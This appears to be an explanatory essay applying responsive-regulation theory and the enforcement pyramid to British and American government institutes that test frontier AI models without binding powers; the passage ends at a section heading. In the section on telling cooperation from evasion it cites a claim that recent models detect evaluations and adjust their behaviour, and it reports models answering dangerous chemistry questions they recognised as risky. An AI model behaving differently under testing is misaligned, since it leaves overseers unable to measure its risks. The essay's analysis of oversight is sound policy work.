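# Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid for AI testing bodies without binding powers

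## What government AI testing institutes can and cannot require

Responsive regulation is a theory of how governments get firms to behave well, set out in 1992 by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate towards penalties if the firm resists, and ease off if it begins to cooperate. In their view, persuasion works largely because the firm knows that penalties could follow.

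Since 2023, Britain and the United States have each run a public institute that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their public release. These institutes fit the enforcement pyramid poorly because they have no penalty to escalate to. They can ask a developer for a model and tell the developer what they found, but they cannot punish a developer that refuses to provide one.

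### What testers need from a developer

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. They check, for instance, whether the model could help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily users can get round its trained refusals. One recent test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI produced in partnership with the American institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions concern work that could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

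Putting a set of questions to a model requires little more than a way to send it text. Testing that could change a release requires much more. Testers need time before the launch, because a flaw found the day after is already in users' hands. They need copies of the model without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a great deal of information about them, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell how much would come out if somebody got past it. They need to know something about how the developer trained the model and what filters the finished product will have, or they cannot be sure they are testing what customers will get. They also need to be able to call the company's engineers about odd results, since a low score can mean a weak model or a badly configured test.

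Only the developer can supply any of this for an unreleased model. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can download the model and run it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the American institute, lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 among the institute's publications. Both are Chinese models with public weights, so the institute didn't need permission to test them. The institutes depend on developers' goodwill to test closed models, especially in the weeks before a release.

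### The British institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks of AI, inform government decisions and help make AI more secure. By then, AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the House of Commons, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists.

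AISI has a good reputation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

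### The American institute and its three names

The American institute also began in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It stayed inside NIST, which began describing it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

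The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). NIST had put the new term on its topic page, *Super intelligence*, by 30 September. FedScoop described the centre as "recently renamed" on 28 October, so the name changed between the order and that date.

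The renaming gave the centre no new power. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 description of the centre's job, with "SI" in place of "AI". Wiley notes that existing contracts and other earlier documents remain unchanged unless someone amends them. Trump said the new term is "much more accurate", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, interprets the label as an attempt to improve the technology's image. Neither explanation concerns testing.

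CAISSI's stated mandate is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for back doors and other problems. Finally, it is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This last task is in tension with the others, because the same office tests developers' products and argues their case overseas, which makes it more like a trade partner than an inspector.

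The US centre is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

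The centre still publishes some research, although the same report claims it has stopped. NIST's list includes draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user, which uses the new "SI" vocabulary and is open for comment until February 2027. The criticism is stronger for the centre's reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing them.

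### What the testing agreements contain

Developers share models with the American centre under negotiated agreements. The most detailed public description is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The agreements provide for evaluation before and after release and for joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through a task force that the centre convenes. According to NIST, developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, so on that point at least the testers often get what they need.

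NIST announced no minimum testing period, no list of facts about training that a developer must supply, and no consequence for a company that withdraws. It did say that the agreements were drafted with room to respond to rapid advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it also means that much depends on what the parties are willing to do at the time. Terms can also change with policy. NIST said the three new agreements built on partnerships it had announced earlier, which the parties had since renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

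The centre used a more standard type of agreement with Scale AI, the Collaborative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), under which a federal body and a private one do research together. It has another CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit. A company enters a CRADA because it expects to gain from the research. NIST calls the developers' agreements "voluntary".

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This total is not directly comparable with AISI's 30, so it doesn't show that the smaller body does more. NIST counted evaluations, while Narayan counted models, and one model can go through several evaluations. NIST's total also includes assessments made after release.

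### What the law lets them demand

Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK's AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, which would leave a medical system, for example, to the regulator for medicine. Clark did not say whether the government planned to grant the powers. The answer also did not address the problem AISI exists to study, because a frontier model has no single point of use and the testing happens before it is used at all.

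The American centre has an even weaker legal basis. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish it in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the centre exists by executive decision, and Lutnick's reorganisation showed how far a cabinet secretary can remake it by announcement. The administration was not seeking powers for it either. On the day of the renaming order, the vice president spoke of a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. That September Trump also asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, according to ABC News,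 the administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that carmakers must meet. Neither AISI nor CAISI has equivalent powers over AI developers. If a developer turns either institute away, the institute cannot fine it, delay its launch or seize the model.

A developer that refuses testing forgoes a search for flaws by government specialists, some of whom can work with classified material, and perhaps some official goodwill. A company that trusts its own testers and has friends in government may not miss either very much. Purchasers, consumer regulators and legislatures can make refusing worse for the developer, but an institute cannot count on them to act and does not control when they do.

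### Access, disclosure and action

A developer can also fall short of full cooperation without refusing outright. It can send the model late, explain very little about it, or hear the findings and release the model anyway. An institute without binding powers has no remedy for any of these. Asking whether developers "cooperate" is therefore not enough, because giving timely access, explaining the model and acting on findings are separate things, and a developer can do one without the others.

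Access means that a developer lets the institute test its models. In October 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access is the part of cooperation that governments can count most easily, and the published totals of models and evaluations measure little else.

Disclosure means telling the institute what it needs to know to interpret its tests. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well because they have learned the test, whatever their real ability. Scale therefore kept the DualChem questions out of circulation. When testers use an older, public set of questions, they need the developer to tell them whether the training data included it. A company could give testers complete access to its model but withhold that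 information, leaving them with a misleading score. NIST lists information-sharing among the purposes of its May agreements but does not specify which information.

Action means changing the model, or the plan for releasing it, because of what the testers found. In an April answer, Narayan said AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". If this is true in every case, it is the best argument for the arrangement. But Narayan did not name a model or a change, or say how often developers heard a finding and released the model unaltered. NIST calls the American version "voluntary product improvements", which acknowledges that developers decide whether to make them.

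Narayan also told the Commons that government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of what they build. Yet AISI relies on those companies, and on the US government's tolerance, for access to the models it tests. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

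Developers hand unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off, to institutes that could not have demanded them. They may do so because the institute approaches them as a partner. A law could force a company to surrender a model, but it could not so easily force engineers to be candid about it. Another possible reason is that cooperation has so far required little sacrifice, in which case developers will stop when a finding threatens a launch they care about. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until an institute asks for something the developer would rather keep.

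## The enforcement pyramid and the argument behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, expected almost any firm to have both principled and selfish motives for cooperating. Their theory is advice to a regulator that cannot tell in advance which motive will be stronger. They developed it for mines, factories and nursing homes, where many inspectors already had the power to punish.

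### From coal mines to a general theory

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, regulators and academics had long argued about why companies obey the law. Most regulators believed in persuasion, while most academics who studied them believed in deterrence. Many of these academics took the regulators' mildness as a sign of capture, meaning that the agencies had come to serve the industries they oversaw. The regulators tended to reply that academics had no idea how to get results.

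Braithwaite had come to the question through fieldwork. His 1985 book on coal mine safety, *To Punish or Persuade*, rejected both consistent punishment and consistent persuasion and contained the first version of the enforcement pyramid. He also interviewed executives at pharmaceutical companies and followed nursing home inspectors on their rounds in Australia and the United States.

He often saw profit-making nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anybody. When he asked why, managers told him that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. He also came across a drug company that kept fairly high standards in a poor country with effectively no drug regulation. Fear of punishment cannot explain these cases. But plenty of businesses behaved worse. Homes can save on staff by tying residents down, and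 in 1986 those in Nevada restrained 77 percent of their residents.

Braithwaite thought it was a mistake to sort firms into good and bad ones and treat them accordingly, because the same people behaved differently from one situation to the next. Over three days, he saw one administrator act out of real concern for her residents, love of control and financial calculation. Companies vary even more, since a regulator may deal with a helpful manager one month and an obstructive one the next. It is therefore safer to respond to what a firm does without judging its character.

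### Why neither punishment nor persuasion works alone

An inspector who opens with threats insults managers who meant to comply. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that the nurses from a rival agency "always assume the worst". Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a taxpayer, Smith, who has misread the rules and claimed too large a deduction. Smith will probably apologise and pay if the auditor treats this as a mistake, but if accused of cheating, Smith stops thinking about what the law requires and starts thinking about how to beat the auditor.

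Whole industries can react as Smith did. The scholars Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan had found that businesses that resent their inspectors teach one another legal ways to resist them. Firms look for loopholes, officials write narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking small visible breaches while larger dangers go unnoticed. Litigation is also expensive. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity will spend more time in court than in mines. Where technology changes quickly, written rules fall behind, so the regulator has to rely heavily on persuasion.

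Persuasion alone has a simpler weakness, because firms interested mainly in money will exploit it and honest firms will then watch their competitors profit from cheating. Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if they believed that the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, punishment is mainly useful for keeping the 75 percent honest, and a regulator can do this by punishing very few firms.

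Friendly inspectors also learn more. In the coal mines, safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point out where to find the fault and the paperwork. An inspector who arrives looking for a prosecution is told much less. Ayres and Braithwaite thought friendliness only partly explained these tips. Some informants thought it was right to speak up, and some calculated that the people who helped the inspector were the least likely to be punished. Nobody would make that calculation about an agency that never punishes, so on Ayres and Braithwaite's account sanctions help to produce disclosure as well as compliance.

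### The pyramid of sanctions

The enforcement pyramid puts these points in order. Ayres and Braithwaite's example has six levels, and an inspector who found that a factory had removed the safety guards from its machines would start at the bottom.

1. **Persuasion.** The inspector explains the danger and agrees with the manager on a date for putting the guards back. Most cases should end here, which is why the pyramid is broadest at its base.
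2. **Warning letter.** If the date passes, the agency writes to the company, so that there is a record of the breach and the company knows that worse may follow.
3. **Civil penalty.** The agency imposes a fine, or asks a court to, without a criminal charge.
4. **Criminal penalty.** Prosecutors charge the company or its managers. A conviction costs them their good name as well as money. Executives who had lived through corporate scandals told Braithwaite and his colleague Brent Fisse that they cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though it seldom did much harm to profits.
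5. **Licence suspension.** The factory closes until it is safe.
6. **Licence revocation.** The company loses its permission to operate, which Ayres and Braithwaite call corporate capital punishment.

The regulator moves up the pyramid only when the firm resists, and comes back down when the firm reforms. The width of each level represents how much enforcement happens there, so very few firms should reach the top.

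Suspension and revocation can also work on firms that fines do not deter. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so hated taking instructions from the government that they let it put them out of business. A fine would not have made them comply, but closing the home still protected the residents. Suspension and revocation can also stop a violation so profitable that no realistic fine would outweigh the gain.

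Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the pyramid needs many levels because a regulator that could only threaten to close the firm would not be believed. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it over an ordinary breach, because the public would not accept it. The stations know this, so they can ignore the regulator in all but extreme cases. Juries similarly acquit when the penalty for a crime seems excessive to them. An agency therefore needs a penalty that people will accept as fair for each degree of misconduct, including the minor ones.

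Intermediate penalties also discourage delay. A firm can often save money by negotiating for months over a breach it could have fixed at once, since at worst it pays later what it would have paid now. If penalties and inspections increase while the firm stalls, it loses that saving.

The six levels are only an example. Ayres and Braithwaite thought they might suit workplace safety, environmental protection or nursing homes but would not suit banking, and they cared more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular penalties. That shape requires a regulator to have a slightly harsher penalty in reserve at every stage.

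### The pyramid of regulatory strategies

Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for a whole industry, in which the government escalates by changing the system of regulation. The base is self-regulation, in which the government agrees on a goal with the industry and lets companies decide how to meet it. If they abuse that freedom, the government can move to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary regulation in which officials write the rules and choose when to punish, and finally to regulation in which punishment for a violation is automatic.

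Enforced self-regulation is the most original of these. Each company must write rules to fit its own operations and submit them for public approval. The company then polices its own staff, and if it fails, the government enforces the company's rules against it. Braithwaite proposed the idea in a 1982 article. According to a later chapter on his work in *Regulatory Theory*, it gave businesses a large role but kept the state central to setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. A company that publishes a safety policy which nobody else can approve or enforce is practising ordinary self-regulation, however detailed the policy is.

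Automatic punishment is at the top because it binds the government as well as the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite compare it to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy can see it will have to fight. But automatic punishment also makes regulation rigid and adversarial, so both sides have reason to make one of the milder systems work.

The prospect of a harsher system gives companies a reason to watch one another. One firm's misconduct can lead to stricter rules for all its competitors, so a trade association may press a reckless member to behave. Ayres and Braithwaite thought governments had a lot of room to bluff about imposing such a system, because a new regulatory regime would be very costly and its likelihood is hard to estimate.

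### Enforcement as a repeated game

The argument so far depends on firms having some conscience, but the political scientist John Scholz gave much the same advice while assuming they have none. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a firm that cares only about its costs and deals with the same agency repeatedly.

Scholz began with two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and its regulator cooperated on changes to production, which Scholz estimates cut emissions by 100 tons a year for perhaps $2 million a year. In another, the two sides went to court, and the company eventually installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. Emissions fell by 75 tons at best, and the company's costs probably exceeded $3 million a year. Both sides did better by cooperating, but each could do better still by cheating while the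 other cooperated.

The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to the firm in a single round, with higher numbers better for the firm.

| | Regulator trusts the firm | Regulator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm does better by evading. It gets 5 instead of 3 from a trusting regulator and 1 instead of 0 from a hostile one. The regulator can work this out, so it begins hostile and the firm ends up with 1, though both would have done better by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

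Repetition changes the calculation because the regulator can respond to what the firm did last time. How much this matters to the firm depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 values 10 points next round as much as 8 points now. The discount factor is lower if the firm is short of money or thinks there may not be a next round.

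Suppose the regulator trusts the firm until it evades once and is then hostile for ever. An evading firm gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, while a complying firm gets 3 every time. By evading, it gains 2 today (5−3) and loses 2 in each round after that (3−1). With a discount factor of w, the later losses are worth 2w/(1−w) today. They equal the gain when w is 0.5, which is also what the general formula gives:

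(5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5

The numerator is the firm's gain from evading instead of complying. The denominator is the difference between the firm's payoff from exploiting a trusting regulator and its payoff under a hostile one. A firm with a discount factor of at least 0.5 has no reason to evade, even if it has no moral motive to comply.

Suppose open conflict hurts the firm less, perhaps because fines are small or inspectors are few, so that the firm gets 2.5 a round from it. The threshold rises to (5−3)/(5−2.5), or 0.8. If the firm gets 3 from conflict, the same as from cooperation, the threshold is 1. No real firm values the future quite as much as the present, so every firm will evade and cooperation will collapse. Friendliness from the regulator in the early rounds would not change the result in this example, because the firm loses nothing when cooperation ends.

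For comparison, Scholz put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at about 20 percent a year, which he converted to a discount factor of 0.8. Such a company would cooperate comfortably if the payoff from hostility were 1. If the payoff were 2.5, the company would be exactly at the threshold for cooperation, and a slightly more impatient competitor would evade.

### What tit-for-tat adds

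Permanent hostility is a strong threat, but it gives a firm that has already cheated no reason to reform. Scholz and Braithwaite both preferred tit-for-tat, in which the regulator begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the firm did in the previous round. The regulator therefore retaliates immediately but forgives as soon as the firm complies. Tit-for-tat had consistently done well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments between strategies submitted by game theory experts, because it could draw cooperation from many different opponents.

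Forgiveness does create an opening for the firm. It can evade and collect 5, comply for one round under a hostile regulator and get 0, and then evade again once the regulator has forgiven it. Over each pair of rounds the firm gets 5 + 0, compared with 3 + 3w from steady cooperation. Cooperation is at least as good only if

w ≥ (5−3)/(3−0) = 2/3

Firms must therefore be more patient to cooperate with a tit-for-tat regulator than with one that never forgives. At a discount factor of 0.6, for instance, a firm would cooperate under the threat of permanent hostility, but under tit-for-tat it would alternate between cheating and cooperating.

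In return, the regulator can bring a firm that has stopped complying back to cooperation. To regain trust, the firm must comply for one round at a payoff of 0 before it gets 3 again. Whether this is worthwhile also depends on the firm's payoff from continued conflict. If that payoff is 1 per round, a firm with a discount factor above one third prefers to return to cooperation. If it is 2.5, the discount factor must be above 0.83.

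| Firm's payoff from mutual hostility | Discount factor needed to deter permanent evasion | Discount factor needed to prefer a return to cooperation over continued conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weak penalties thus make firms more likely to leave a cooperative arrangement and make those that have left less likely to come back.

Scholz also showed that the speed of detection matters. If an agency takes two years instead of one to discover an evasion, the firm benefits from it for longer before the agency responds. A discount factor of 0.8 over one year becomes 0.64 over two, which is below the two-thirds that tit-for-tat requires in the example above. Slower detection alone would therefore be enough to end cooperation.

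Cooperation also depends on how much the regulator asks for. In another of Scholz's worked examples, cooperation costs the firm $9,400 and requires a discount factor of 0.67. Adding $150 to that cost raises the required discount factor to 0.92. A regulator with an excellent record of voluntary cooperation on modest requests may therefore lose that cooperation after asking for only a little more.

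Penalties can lower the required discount factor again. In the same example, Scholz introduced an expected penalty of $1,000 for evading a strict agency, with reductions for compliant firms and for firms under lenient enforcement, and the required factor fell from 0.67 to 0.24. But he got almost the same result, 0.23, without any penalties by letting firms under cooperative enforcement use methods that cut their costs by 10 percent. Cooperation in the model depends on the difference between how the agency treats firms that cooperate and how it treats firms that do not. An agency can create that difference by offering a valuable benefit that it can withdraw. In Scholz's example the benefit is flexibility about a costly legal rule, so an agency with no rules to relax would have to find another.

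The regulator must also be willing to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite extended Scholz's game to include capture, which they modelled as lobbying that makes the agency care about the firm's payoff as well as its own. A little capture can be useful because it stops the agency from making unreasonable demands on a cooperative firm. With too much, the agency would rather be cheated than retaliate, so the firm can evade in every round. The conditions that encourage cooperation, such as the same inspectors meeting the same few companies year after year, also encourage capture. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue or prosecute if the regulator would not.

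### The benign big gun

Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier surveyed 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found one group that had enormous powers but regulated very mildly. The Reserve Bank could take over other banks and seize gold, the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a station's licence, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at extraordinary cost. The core members of this group hardly ever used such powers or prosecuted anyone, and commentators described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

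Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". They argued that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the more of its work a regulator can do at the bottom. A firm that knows the agency could close it down will take a quiet request seriously. The agency can then be polite, which keeps the goodwill of firms that wanted to comply anyway. An agency with weak sanctions must either use them constantly and lose that goodwill, or hold them back and risk being ignored.

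The survey is weak evidence for this. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that their data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals. The survey shows that agencies often had both strong powers and a gentle manner, but this could also happen if industry had captured the agencies and they no longer dared to use their powers. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, class the pyramid and tit-for-tat as prescriptions for enforcers. Field tests are needed to find out whether regulators who follow them get better results.

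Ayres and Braithwaite also argued from psychology, citing more than 50 studies of how rewards, deadlines and surveillance affect motivation. When people feel that an outside incentive is controlling them, they often lose interest in the activity once the incentive is gone. From this and related research on moral behaviour, Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that a regulator should use the least pressure that will work, since firms are more likely to adopt a standard as their own if nobody has forced it on them. Much of the research involved children and college students, so applying it to corporations is a considerable extrapolation.

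The argument seems to count against having a severe sanction, or "big gun", at all. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was to keep the sanction in the background. For example, a taxpayer named Smith thinks of cheating on the annual return, then of trouble with the tax office. That second thought is enough to make Smith drop the idea without calculating the odds of an audit, and Smith would put the decision down to honesty. A sanction can work this way only if people know about it without being reminded. In Ayres and Braithwaite's view, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, did the reverse. Its inspectors constantly handed out small fines with no serious penalty behind them, which annoyed firms without frightening them.

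Because so much depends on what firms believe, a regulator can sometimes rely on its reputation. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led to trivial fines. The inspectors stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and acted as though any polluter who held out would inevitably end up there. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where a single determined company could expose it. An agency can also weaken its own reputation. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal publicly called it a toothless tiger because of gaps in its legislation. The Tribunal still had strong powers in other areas, but Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters would keep believing in them.

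Greater severity does not always help, even on the theory's own terms. A sanction too drastic to use is hardly a threat, and a firm that would be ruined by complying with the law may decide that it has nothing to lose by breaking the law. Braithwaite (2014) later restricted the claim further in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, arguing that violence at the peak of a pyramid can be counterproductive. The defensible version of the claim is that a regulator can be gentlest when its strongest sanction is severe, usable and widely seen as legitimate.

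### The pyramid of supports

The 1992 pyramid is mostly about what happens to firms that fall short, and has little for a firm that already meets the standard but could do much better. Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports to fill this gap. The *Responsive Regulation* page on his website shows it beside the pyramid of sanctions, with pharmaceuticals as an example. The regulator again begins with education and persuasion, but this time about something the firm does well. It then moves up through praise to prizes or grants that help the firm go further, with public honours for the best performers at the top. The site also lists a 2007 book on aged care, written with Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, whose subtitle refers to this "new pyramid".

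Unlike penalties, supports address failures caused by a lack of knowledge or skill. A nursing home may give poor care because its managers don't know how to do better. Fining the home takes away money without teaching them how, whereas training or expert advice might solve the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite had already suggested in 1992 that regulators steer incompetent firms towards consultants, but the later version makes building a firm's capacity a routine part of the regulator's work.

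In his 2011 essay *The Essence of Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite restated the theory as nine principles. He compared regulating a company to raising a child, which is complicated in theory, though ordinary people manage it with a few rules of thumb. He meant the principles for businesses and campaign groups as well as governments, since they all try to regulate one another.

Several principles concern how the regulator should hold a conversation. It should consider the context before applying any theory, listen to the people affected, and agree with them on outcomes and how to monitor them. It should use resistance to learn what is wrong with its own design. It should praise firms that show commitment, help the leaders improve so that other firms improve too, and make clear that it prefers to get results through support and education. If it has to escalate, it should bring in other organisations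 to add pressure. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) had paid particular attention to this approach for countries with weak regulators. The regulator should also ask firms to take responsibility for putting things right before it holds them responsible for what went wrong, and it should evaluate its own results.

The principle on sanctions keeps the core of the 1992 argument. A regulator should let firms know that it has a range of penalties, that the most severe are formidable and that it will use them as a last resort, but it should avoid making threats. The difference between informing and threatening is small in practice. For example, a regulator might publish its enforcement policy and never mention it in a meeting, so that the firm knows the consequences of refusing without feeling accused of planning to refuse.

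Braithwaite offered the supports alongside sanctions. He wrote in 2011 that most regulation could consist of collaborative capacity building because the regulator could escalate to tough enforcement when collaboration failed.

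## What the argument assumes, and whether frontier model testing fits

Ayres and Braithwaite drew their examples from industries where an inspector could visit a mine or a nursing home, compare it with the legal requirements, and return the next year. AI testing institutes work in different conditions. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether governments could license AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. They found a similar mismatch, because drug regulation depends on features of the drug industry that frontier AI only partly shares. Responsive regulation depends on at least five conditions of its own.

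### Telling cooperation from evasion

A regulator that trusts firms that behave well and penalizes those that don't has to be able to tell them apart. This is hard even with pollution, which inspectors can measure. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Heyes (2000) notes that agencies usually list a factory as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

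Baldwin and Black complain that regulators can learn a good deal from theories of enforcement about responding to a breach, but very little about finding one. Their example is English sea fishing, where officials could inspect only a small share of boats and relied on skippers to report their own catches. Nobody could work out how many infringements the officials missed.

Suppose an AI developer gives an institute a weaker version of its model than the one it plans to sell. The testers find little, and the developer's record of cooperation looks perfect. The testers could repeat their questions on the public product, but it has filters that the test copy may have lacked, so a lower score would not show whether the test copy was weaker. A higher score would suggest that it was, though the developer may have kept training the model until launch.

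Heyes describes "sanitized areas" in factories, clean but useless parts of a plant that exist to improve the firm's odds of passing when an inspector takes samples. In Heyes's model, firms choose how much to spend on being hard to inspect. More frequent inspections lead them to spend more, while more thorough inspections lead them to spend less, provided thoroughness makes concealment less effective. Heyes therefore recommends fewer and deeper inspections wherever firms can easily hide things. If this holds for AI, an institute would do better to study a few models closely than to raise the number of models it reports testing.

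A developer might instead hand over the real model three days before launch. The testers would not know whether the company had finished late or had deliberately left them too little time to find problems. NIST announced no minimum testing period for its agreements, so a three-day window would not break any published promise. An institute would lose goodwill if it treated an honest delay as evasion, but excusing a deliberate one would teach every developer that three days are enough.

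A model the developer keeps for its own use is the hardest to notice, because pre-deployment testing begins with a planned release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies can hardly conceal a new medicine. They must register it before testing it on people, and insurers pay only for products on an approved list. A drug company also earns nothing from a medicine it never sells, whereas an AI developer can profit from an unreleased model by using it to write software or do research. An institute might not learn that such a model exists, even though someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company.

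An institute can get a misleading result from a frontier model even when the developer cooperates completely. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Threatening the developer would not help, because it may not know how its model behaves outside the tests either. Rost contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so a court order could largely fix the problem. Rost's wider claim, that disclosure becomes less useful as AI systems outstrip their overseers, is a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

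### Expecting to meet again

The repeated game works only if both sides expect to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of a one-off customs offender in a foreign country, who will always cheat if they care only about money.

Medicines are close to the opposite case. Carpenter and Ezell explain that patents help make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a rich company depends on approvals it has not yet won. A good reputation with the regulator can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait.

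Frontier AI testing seems to fit the argument at first, because a few developers repeatedly bring new models to the same institutes. Scholz's average company had a discount factor of 0.8 over a year. If it released a model every three months, its discount factor from one release to the next would be about 0.95, well above the two-thirds that tit-for-tat required in the earlier example.

But the discount factor also has to include the chance of another round. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its next release will settle the race with its competitors, after which an institute's goodwill will no longer matter. Its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.66, which is just too low for cooperation. This can happen even if the developer is wrong about the race. The developer is also likely to gain most from evasion on the release it considers decisive. An institute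 could therefore have good access for years and then lose it for the model that most needs testing.

Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed a refinement from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who suggested treating political life as a series of separate episodes and following the maxim "Forgive but never forget". An institute could treat each release as an episode, starting on friendly terms but remembering which developer had been late or secretive the last time. To do this, it would need to keep long records and have a secure future. The American centre has changed its name and leadership, so a developer that does it a favour cannot be confident that anyone will be there to return it.

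### A standard to comply with

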